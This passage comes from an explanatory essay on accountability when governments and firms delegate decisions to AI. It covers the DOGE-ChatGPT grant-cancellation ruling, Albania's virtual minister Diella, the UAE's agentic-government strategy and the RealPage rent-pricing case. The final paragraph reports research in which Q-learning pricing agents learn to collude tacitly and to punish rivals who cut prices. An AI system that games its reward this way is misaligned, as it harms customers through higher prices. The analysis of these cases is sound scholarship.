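The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to draw out the context in the descriptions and inform the rationales, and that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to the catchphrase of comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who blamed the devil for her behaviour. She also pointed out that lawyers who file briefs citing cases invented by AI cannot escape punishment by blaming the software.

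She held that ChatGPT had been the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, made a connection with DEI the test, and then adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. When lawyers questioned him about particular examples, he defended ChatGPT's answers as correct.

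McMahon's reasoning resembles the Canadian tribunal's in the Air Canada chatbot case, and an Albanian court has adopted a similar principle. But McMahon had more evidence than the tribunal about the choice to use the system. She could name the people who made that choice and quote their instructions.

Part of her answer depends on DOGE having copied the rationales into its own spreadsheets. If an agency instead connected a chatbot directly to its payment system, a yes could cancel a grant before any official saw the answer, so no official would have adopted it. But the agency would still have chosen the tool, the question and the consequence of a yes, so it would be odd if removing the last human step also removed the agency's responsibility. Pintarich's case over the Australian tax office's letter came close to that result.

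### Whether a new administration may change priorities

The government also argued more broadly that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). This defence did not depend on who had classified the grants. Voters had elected a president with different priorities, and the Supreme Court has held that the government need not pay for every activity the Constitution protects. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), for example, it upheld rules that kept federal family-planning money away from abortion.

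McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different scholarship in future if it stays within the law. She distinguished *Rust* because Congress had barred using that money for abortion, and the official it had authorised wrote the rules. Congress had set no such limit on the NEH. It had told the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE had therefore treated some of the agency's statutory purposes as reasons for cancellation. It had also applied its test to grants already awarded, instead of announcing a rule for future applicants.

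This answer leaves a lot of room for political choice. Congress could amend the NEH's purposes, subject to the Constitution, and a chairperson could favour other subjects within the existing purposes, but neither would give DOGE the right to decide.

### What the court ordered

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, ordered it to withdraw the letters and told it to notify everyone affected. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and awarded no damages. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so neither man had to pay personally. McMahon also refused to impose penalties over deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to destroy evidence.

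The limit on payment reflects a dispute over which court should hear such cases. The government argued that grants are contracts and that the claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the United States. The Supreme Court had sided at least partly with the government on that question in two emergency orders in 2025 about other cancelled grants. McMahon replied that the recipients in her case based their claims on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers, not on a contract, and that the other court could not give them the order they wanted. According to WTOP News, it was not clear on the evening of her ruling whether the government planned to appeal. McMahon kept control of the case so that she could enforce her orders.

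### What an authorised official could still do

McMahon rejected the ChatGPT defence without qualification. Under her ruling, officials who adopt a chatbot's classification are as responsible for it as if they had written it themselves, though she did not bar them from using chatbots. Her decision does not bind other courts because she is a federal trial judge.

If a properly appointed NEH chairperson asked ChatGPT the same question about DEI and personally cancelled every grant that received a yes, the objection that DOGE lacked authority would disappear, although the chairperson would still need a legal basis for ending grants already awarded. The free speech objection would remain, as would the equal protection objection wherever the answers depended on race, religion or sex. The chairperson might avoid both by instead asking ChatGPT which recipients had failed to file legally required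 financial reports. The main danger would then be that ChatGPT misread a file.

The plaintiffs had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary and so broke the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not rule on that claim, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and the Supreme Court's orders had left doubt about whether she could hear it. She left the NEH free to act in future on "lawful and individualized grounds", but did not say how much of a file an official must read before relying on a chatbot's one-sentence answer.

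## How the leaders of Albania and the United Arab Emirates assigned state work to AI

The prime ministers of Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced their plans for AI publicly, before most of the software existed, whereas the DOGE staff who used ChatGPT to help choose grants to cancel did not tell the agency's acting chairman. Edi Rama promised that an AI "minister" would decide who wins Albania's public contracts. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum promised to move half of the UAE's federal government to AI agents within two years. It is clear who made these choices, but much less clear who would answer for a particular result, such as a lost contract or a refused residence permit.

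### What Rama announced and what the decrees said

On 11 September 2025, after winning the May election, Rama presented his new cabinet to a meeting of his Socialist Party. He introduced one member, Diella (Albanian for "sun"), as a creation of AI. According to Dawn, he said Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that this would make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free".

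Diella had been running since January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The Austrian outlet Kosmo reports that the state developed it with Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the actor Anila Bisha supplied its face and voice.

The legal texts were much narrower than the announcement. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree asking Rama to form a government. It also made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the English wording quoted by Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the rest of the cabinet and repeated that responsibility. The German broadcaster DW noted that Diella was not among the 16 members Begaj approved. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did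 not describe Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

The Albanian government's own website described Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence (Java News, *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*). Rama also gave the avatar some of his speaking time in parliament, arguing that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities (quoted in Koha, *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

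### What Diella has done in tenders

Rama's statements suggest that Diella had not yet decided any tenders by November 2026. In March he said the state should finish moving public procurement to AI in 2027, as part of Albania's bid to join the European Union. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that he also admitted the country did not yet meet EU standards in this area.

At a press conference that spring, he said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, according to the Albanian Government transcript. The World Bank, which reviews projects it helps to finance, had just cleared them, so the government was now ready to start building. In November, when he presented a new model of centralised purchasing, Rama was still announcing that work on the system was beginning, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

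The planned system would collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so that the company could add them to a bid with one click and no official could tamper with them. It would also take over drafting technical specifications, calculating the maximum price, and reviewing and evaluating the bids. Each of these steps can determine who wins. For instance, a specification that only one company can meet decides the winner before anyone compares prices.

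So far, Diella's work has consisted of helping citizens. In a video message in November 2026, the government credited it with more than three million interactions and help in issuing over 160,000 documents since its launch, as 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. The message described procurement as a new task. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article, reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry in December 2025 with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, although nobody had built the system that was supposed to do this.

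Rama also cited favourable figures on competition. Contracts with only one bidder made up 23.5% of the total in Albania, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, and the average procedure attracted 3.7 bidders instead of 3.2. The planned AI system cannot have caused these results either. Rama credited some of the savings in procurement to a central purchasing body, which now runs tenders that ministries used to run. That change also took authority away from ministers, and it did not require AI.

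Rama has since scaled back the promise. In November he announced a second system, Gjoni, which would handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. He added that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This would give a losing bidder at least some evidence to take to court. But Rama did not explain who would do a manual review or whether it could change the winner.

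### The investigation into the agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created Diella. It also runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure, and reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, put under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times (2025). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

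The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders and steered millions of euros to companies connected with two businessmen. Police arrested both men in the summer of 2026, one in France.

Prosecutors also allege that the group threatened competitors. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, includes the account of Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur. He said that in August 2025 men with a police siren on their car abducted him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless his company withdrew complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

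The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and prosecutors had indicted none of the accused by mid-August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Karçanaj, by then the former director, was still under investigation in early November. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a requirement to report to police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

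Rama first responded that "we have to wait and see". The governing majority welcomed the prosecutors' work but did not discuss political responsibility, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). When the opposition called for him to resign, Rama replied that AKSHI had saved citizens more than €600 million and 7,000 years of queuing. The government has since created a state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to work alongside the agency. Rama presented it as a way to pay and recruit better specialists.

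If the allegations are true, they also expose a weakness in the plan for AI tenders. Suppose three companies would have bid €10 million, €11 million and €12 million for a contract, but threats keep the two cheaper ones from bidding. Software that evaluates the bids will correctly rank the €12 million offer first, because it is the only one. The state then pays €2 million too much, even though nobody tampered with the software. A system that also researched the market might detect the high price, unless someone had fed it inflated values from earlier tenders.

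People who control the software can abuse it more easily than outsiders can. Denisa Kele, an IT lecturer in Tirana quoted by Kosmo, warned that Diella could become a well-disguised tool for abuse if the people who programmed it are under suspicion. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation, told OCCRP that the main question is who controls the data. A minister who gives up decisions on tenders may lose what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but some of it passes to whoever writes the scoring rule.

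### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. The judges considered the case in May 2026 and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October.

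Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement. The judges considered three powers under which they might have heard the complaint and found that none applied.

| Power of the court | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|
| To review general rules made by state bodies | The decrees addressed one person, Rama, and laid down no general rule |
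| To settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers | The members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute, and it did not directly harm them |
| To review the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders | The case did not involve an actual office-holder |

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. It let Rama's decrees stand partly because it found that Diella, the virtual minister, is not legally a minister. It described Diella as an AI program that is not a natural person and cannot act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The judgment, which *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes at length, adds that Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, property or liability of its own.

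The judges then went beyond the dispute and reasoned that public powers belong to the bodies and officials to whom the constitution and the law give them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. Responsibility for actions taken through AI stays with the body or official that holds the power, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). The court's conditions for public use of AI include a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against biased results and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data (Radio Nacional, 2026). Officials may not use the technology as an excuse, a principle similar to one in the American ruling on ChatGPT and the humanities grants.

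Albania had little law that met these conditions. In December 2025 two Albanian civil society groups, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the state's methodology for AI was only guidance. The existing instruments set no clear legal obligations and no mechanism for oversight, liability or human rights impact assessment. The court's ruling did not depend on its conditions, so the government could keep the decrees without first meeting them.

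The principle would also be awkward to apply to a tender scored by AI. Suppose that in 2028 a system ranks the bids for hospital equipment, and the central purchasing body signs a contract with the top-ranked company. Under the court's reasoning, the purchasing body answers for the award because it holds the legal power. Under the decrees, Rama answers for how the system functions. If a losing bidder suspects a fault in the scoring rule, the purchasing body might reply that it did not write the rule, and Rama's office that it did not award the contract. The court's reasoning would still hold the purchasing body responsible, but that body can explain the award only if somebody has given it the rule.

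Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have decided the opposition's complaint on its merits and struck out both passages. In their view, a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and an AI system cannot perform that role. They also argued that calling Diella a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, so it was not only a political choice or a matter of image.

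The majority asked what the decrees did in law and found that they did very little, while the dissenters gave weight to what the government had presented to the public, much as Justice Kerr did in the Australian case about the tax office's letter. The majority's approach has a practical benefit, because nobody can now claim that Diella's output has a minister's authority. It also lets the government keep using a title that the court has found to have no legal effect.

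Another judge agreed with the result but thought the court had examined too much, because the finding that the decrees contained no general rule was enough to reject the request and the opposition had not relied on the other two powers. The judge feared that ruling on those powers anyway could make it harder for people to bring such complaints in future.

### Half of a federal government within two years

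The UAE's plan is much larger than Albania's. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed, the country's vice president and prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that 50% of federal sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes him as saying of AI, "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", and he called it a future "executive partner". The project began under directives from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. More than 400 ministers and senior officials then met at a retreat in Abu Dhabi to discuss how to prepare employees for it.

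On 25 November the cabinet, with Sheikh Mohammed in the chair, approved what it called the world's first government strategy for agentic AI. The state news agency WAM (2026) gives its targets:

- Move 50% of government operations, services and procedures to models "supported by Agentic AI".
- Train 80,000 federal employees.
- Run at least 90% of the AI agents' models and systems on secure government infrastructure.
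- Cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least half.
- Improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%.

Some of these targets will be hard to check. A service that already gets 96 cases in 100 right cannot become 90% more accurate. The accuracy target may mean cutting errors by 90%, which would take this service from 40 errors in every 1,000 cases to four, but checking that requires measuring the present error rate first. Progress towards the 50% target depends on whether one counts procedures or cases. If one of a department's 20 procedures accounts for 80% of its cases, the department could reach the target by automating ten of the others, which would affect few people. Automating only the busiest procedure would affect most people but take the department just a tenth of the way to the target.

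The phrase "supported by" is also broad enough to include an agent that only prepares a file for an official, although Sheikh Mohammed spoke in April of AI that decides. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% was achievable if it included services where AI only assists, especially simple ones with many cases. He thought trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

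Most of the agents will run on FedAI, a common platform that the cabinet approved on the same day. Federal bodies reach it through a single secure gateway and can use it to build and share agents. The National reports that 17 national and international partners have joined the platform, which is meant to manage tasks with "little human intervention". The public will mainly encounter Mira, an assistant that lets people request government services in their own language. Sheikh Mohammed has ordered every federal body to connect its services to Mira, which opens in March 2027.

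The government also signed up nine companies to train its staff: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture (WAM, 2026). Several sell AI or the computing power it needs, so some officials who will judge whether an agent suits a task will have learned about agents from companies that could profit from their use.

### Who allocates the work, and under what rules

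The president and the prime minister chose the goal. Below them, a National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, chaired by the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, has the job of achieving it. The cabinet has set up teams to carry out the work. The November announcements contain no criteria for choosing which services go to agents first and no information on whether a ministry may refuse to hand one over.

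They also contain no rules on the three matters that would concern a person whose application an agent had refused:

- **Human approval.** There is no list of decisions that an official must take or confirm. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, recommended in April that governments sort decisions into those they can fully automate, those that need human review and those that people must lead. That was his advice, not the UAE's policy.
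- **Appeal.** The announcements do not describe how someone could challenge an agent's decision or reach a human official.
- **Liability.** They do not assign the cost of an error to the ministry, the operator of FedAI or the supplier. The cabinet did add a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies, which might deal with suppliers' liability, but the announcement does not give its content.

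Existing law on complaints against federal bodies may cover some of this, and ministries may have internal rules, but an applicant cannot rely on an unpublished rule. European applicants at least know in advance that Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives them a right to contest an automated refusal.

### The arguments for and against

The strongest evidence for Albania's programme comes from ordinary services. Rama recalls that a few years ago people had to queue and pay a bribe for a birth certificate, which they can now get free with a click. In 24-ore's *Rama*, he says 95% of services are online. A clerk can sell a place in a queue only if there is a queue and the clerk controls it. Rama applies the same reasoning to contracts because, he says, Albania is a "country of cousins" where it is hard to be entirely impartial.

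But a birth certificate has one correct version, so a website can issue it without judgement. To choose between two bridge designs, someone has to decide how much weight to give price, quality and experience. Online certificates are therefore good evidence that removing clerks can reduce petty bribery, but weaker evidence that software can keep corruption out of large contracts, where the alleged methods at AKSHI included threats against competitors.

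The main argument for AI agents in the UAE is speed. They could process permits and review documents without waiting for each official in turn, and might contact people before they have to apply. Delay also harms people, since a worker who waits five weeks for a permit may lose the job, and no court will record this as a wrongful decision.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan "reckless". Gabriela Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister of digital transformation. Writing soon after the April announcement, they cite Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, and algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho that cut some disabled people's home care by 20% to 50% until courts intervened. They make three objections:

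- A caseworker's mistake harms one person, but an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices.
- When an agent takes a series of decisions, each based on the last, it becomes very hard to trace the cause of an error.
- Automated systems tend to make citizens prove their innocence, which is hardest for people with little time, money or knowledge of the language.

The first objection is partly about how errors cluster. Suppose a ministry handles 100,000 residence renewals a year and an agent misreads a type of employer's filing that appears in 2% of them. It will wrongly refuse up to 2,000 people for the same reason. A hundred caseworkers might make as many mistakes, but they would make different ones, and a colleague might notice. But one correction could fix the agent's error for all 2,000 people, which is impossible with a hundred caseworkers' separate habits. Whether anyone makes that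 correction depends on monitoring and on complaints reaching someone with the power to act, and the UAE has announced little about either.

The historical cases are an imperfect guide to the error rates of agents in 2026. Robodebt applied a crude rule, and a current model that could read payslips might have caught many of its mistakes. The cases are a better guide to what officials do once errors appear. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh go beyond the published facts in predicting that citizens will have "no recourse", since the UAE has not ruled out human appeals. They have a stronger case when they object to judging ministries by "speed of adoption", which they describe as a vendor's measure of success.

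Albania's plan to take documents straight from public registers spares an honest company a lot of paperwork. But if a register wrongly shows an unpaid tax bill, the burden of proof may fall on the company, which would have to get the register corrected before the tender closes. The officials who run the tender could not simply accept a receipt.

### Who can question the two leaders

Several bodies in Albania can examine some part of Rama's choice, and most of them have done so.

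| Body | What it can examine | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | Whether the decrees were valid | It rejected the case without deciding the merits, but set out principles for public use of AI |
| Anti-corruption prosecutors | Crimes in AKSHI's contracts | They were still investigating the former director and others |
| Administrative Court in Tirana | Anila Bisha's claim that the state had no right to use her face and voice for a minister | Bisha had sued in early 2026 and asked for Diella's suspension |
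| Parliament | The government's policy and spending | The opposition had protested, but Rama's party held a majority |
| World Bank | The specifications of a project it helps to finance | It had raised no objection |

None of these bodies has yet made Rama justify the decision to hand tenders to AI. Prosecutors look for crimes, not unwise policies. Bisha's case depends on a contract that she says covered only the e-Albania assistant. The government calls her lawsuit meaningless but has welcomed the chance to settle it in court, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Even so, through these bodies Albanians have learned that Diella has no legal powers and that its creators face serious accusations. Dr Hoxhaj, an expert interviewed by the New York Times, pointed out that the government had not interfered with the investigation of its own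 agency, according to Alfapress' *New York Times*.

The UAE has fewer bodies of this kind. Voters do not choose the president or the prime minister. The Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, can question ministers but cannot stop the cabinet's plan. The man who announced the goal chairs the cabinet that approved the strategy, and a member of that cabinet leads the national committee.

Accountability in Bovens's sense can also mean ministries answering to the leadership, and the UAE seems to have plenty of that. Ministers must meet a deadline, and according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the government will assess them on how fast they adopt AI and how well they master it. A minister who delays an unreliable AI agent would do badly on speed. The strategy also has an accuracy target, which could reward that minister for waiting if the government publishes how it measures errors and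 lets someone outside the cabinet check the figures.

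## How competing landlords came to use the same pricing software

American landlords each decided separately to license software that recommended how much rent to charge, whereas Rama and Sheikh Mohammed each chose for a whole state. Buying such software is an ordinary business decision, but many landlords who competed for the same tenants bought it from one company, RealPage, and let it use private information about their buildings. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, arguing that landlords had in effect agreed to stop competing. RealPage denied it, and the two sides settled without a court deciding who was right.

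### How the software arrived at a rent

RealPage, based in Texas, is the largest US supplier of rent-pricing software. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three of its products. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, collected data from the programs landlords used to run their buildings. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and expected occupancy. A competitor could look up a building's advertised rents but not this information. The third product, LRO, relied on figures landlords typed in.

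RealPage used the pooled data to train the forecasting models behind AI Revenue Management. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a particular building, and two others predicted how likely existing tenants were to renew. When the software ran for a building, it used such forecasts and pooled data from competing buildings to recommend a rent for each type of flat, taking into account how many flats of that type the landlord aimed to fill.

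Rules called guardrails could override the rent the software calculated. Suppose competitors' data gave a floor of $1,400 and a ceiling of $1,800. If the software calculated a rent of $1,330, it recommended $1,400 instead, but it could recommend a calculated rent of $1,890 unchanged. The department objected to this combination of a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling" because it favoured increases.

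Landlords could reject a recommendation, but RealPage made it easier to accept. An auto-accept setting applied recommended rents automatically, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*.

Former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's recommendations, but RealPage has said that the true rates were far lower. The adoption rate is also an imperfect measure of the software's influence, because a landlord who changes a recommended rent of $1,600 to $1,590 has rejected the recommendation but charges almost the same rent.

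### Two landlords with one adviser

Suppose Ana and Ben each own 100 similar flats on the same street, and each can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month.

| Rents | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,600 | 90 tenants, $144,000 a month | 90 tenants, $144,000 a month |
| Ana charges $1,500 and Ben $1,600 | 99 tenants, $148,500 | 84 tenants, $134,400 |
| Both charge $1,500 | 93 tenants, $139,500 | 93 tenants, $139,500 |

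If Ben charges $1,600, Ana gains $4,500 a month by undercutting him. If he charges $1,500, she loses $5,100 by staying at $1,600. She is better off cutting her rent either way, and so is Ben. So both charge $1,500, although each would earn more if both charged $1,600.

Now both license the same program. In Critch and Krueger's grid, this is the case with several people and one AI system. Ana has ten empty flats at $1,600 and would normally worry that Ben is about to undercut her. The program's data show that Ben is still signing leases at $1,600, so it recommends that she hold her rent. It gives Ben the same recommendation because Ana is holding hers. If both accept, each earns $144,000 without speaking to the other. Their 180 tenants pay $100 more a month, and six more flats stay empty.

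A rule to keep rents level with those of similar buildings would be enough to coordinate the two landlords' rents, even if the program isn't designed to maximise their joint income. Each time one landlord accepts a recommendation, it affects the next recommendation the other receives. Paliskara and colleagues found that one shared agent often served its users better than separate agents did, but when the users are competitors, their customers may pay for the improvement.

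Ana could still reject the program's advice and earn the extra $4,500 until Ben responded. So the higher rents last only if both landlords usually accept the advice, which is why auto-accept and the advisers matter. Shared data could also lower rents. If Ben's records showed that he was losing tenants, the program might recommend that Ana cut her rents, unless a hard floor prevented it.

### The complaint and RealPage's defence

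The US Justice Department and eight states sued on 23 August 2024. They alleged that landlords had broken the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, by agreeing with RealPage to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their pricing. They also accused RealPage of unlawfully maintaining a monopoly. It had about 80% of the market for this type of software, which does not mean that it priced 80% of American flats. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. In January 2025 the plaintiffs added six property management companies as defendants.

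Some of the evidence came from internal documents. A RealPage executive told one landlord that competitors' data could help identify days when the rent might rise by $50 instead of $10. Another landlord wrote that he liked the product because its algorithm used other subscribers' data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". Prosecutors selected these remarks, which help show what people in the industry understood but not how much the software raised rents.

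RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). It argued publicly that landlords made their own decisions and that the software recommended reductions as well as increases. The first point is true in the sense that a landlord could refuse a recommendation, and the department's description of the software does not rule out recommended reductions. The department answered that landlords who delegated to the software no longer set rents independently, even if they sometimes changed its recommendations.

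### What the settlement changed

The department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. It lets RealPage keep selling its software but restricts the data the software can use and the features it can include.

| Subject | New rule |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software may generally use only the owner's own private data and public information |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
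| Location | Current models may distinguish between states or regions but not cities; future models may not use private data to distinguish areas within the country |
| Floors and ceilings | Any limits must work equally in both directions, and the landlord must set the percentage |
| Accepting recommendations | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, and each landlord must configure auto-accept individually |
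| Contact between landlords | RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategies or of trends drawn from private data |

In the earlier guardrails example, the software could exceed the $1,800 ceiling by 5% and recommend $1,890. It must now also be able to go 5% below the $1,400 floor and recommend $1,330.

One exception applies when a new building lacks two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building. RealPage may then fill the gap with another owner's private data, but only from a different metropolitan area. It must not give the same substitute data to two competing owners in one area.

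A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months. Government staff may also inspect the code. The restrictions last seven years, but the department can end them after four. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing.

The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, questioned in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) whether these terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. In the example, a program limited to public data could no longer use Ben's signed leases, but it could still use his advertised rent of $1,600 and apply the same rule to him and Ana. Because advertisements might not reveal discounts or renewals, the new terms would make this harder, but not impossible.

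The government replied that its settlement with RealPage fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case was still active at that point (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

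Landlords have settled too. The Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed settlements with Cortland, Greystar and LivCor in 2025, and Willow Bridge followed in July 2026. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, also agreed to pay $7 million to several states.

Renters received much more from a separate class action in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026 the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled denied wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

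### Whether using the same software is an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who independently decide to match one another's prices do not violate it, even if customers pay more. The dispute over shared pricing software is therefore about what landlords or hotels agreed to, and with whom.

If Ana and Ben promised each other to follow the program, they would have a horizontal agreement, one between competitors. Courts treat horizontal price-fixing as illegal without asking whether it had benefits. If each has only a licence from the software company, the licences are vertical agreements, and a court normally weighs their harm to competition against their benefits. Plaintiffs often try to connect the two by alleging a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier, but they still have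 to prove that the competitors agreed with one another.

The first federal appeals court to consider pricing software ruled against the plaintiffs. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), two people brought a class action over room prices on the Las Vegas Strip. They sued several hotel companies that had licensed pricing software from Cendyn. A lower court rejected both of their theories, as Inside Class Actions (2025) explains:

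- The hotels had conspired with one another to charge the prices that Cendyn's software recommended.
- Even without such a conspiracy, the hotels' separate licences had together restrained trade and raised prices.

The plaintiffs dropped the first theory on appeal, according to Mondaq. That left the Ninth Circuit to decide whether competing hotels broke the law by each buying a licence for the same software. On 15 August 2025 the judges held that independent purchases were not enough to break the law, but accepted that hotels would break it if they agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations.

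The American Antitrust Institute asked the full court to reconsider, objecting that the judges had required plaintiffs to prove a causal link between the licences and a restraint on competition. The government had also supported the plaintiffs. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), US agencies had argued in earlier cases that competitors could break Section 1 by using common software to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differed. In the agencies' view, competitors can accept a software company's invitation to act jointly by signing up, without dealing directly with one another.

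The *Gibson* ruling sensibly protects a hotel that buys a popular program without caring who else uses it. It is harder to judge a landlord who buys a program because its recommendations will draw on competitors' private data, and who supplies data in return. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's customers knew about this exchange of data. *Gibson* did not decide whether such an arrangement is legal, and it does not bind the courts in North Carolina and Tennessee that handled the RealPage lawsuits.

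Two states changed their laws in October 2025. One of them, New York, barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses prices or lease terms from several owners. Because the law targets the use of such software, a court does not have to find that landlords agreed with each other. The law covers historical prices as well as current ones, so a program that complied with RealPage's federal settlement might still be unlawful in New York. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech by banning even advice based on public data.

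California's law covers every industry but stays closer to the traditional idea of an agreement. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's price. It also makes a case easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. California would allow Ana and Ben to use the same program if neither had conspired or been coerced, whereas New York might not.

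### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Prices can also stay high when each seller has its own algorithm, with no shared supplier and no exchange of private data. This is usually called *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, although nobody involved may have intended to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, demonstrated it with Q-learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Their simulated sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

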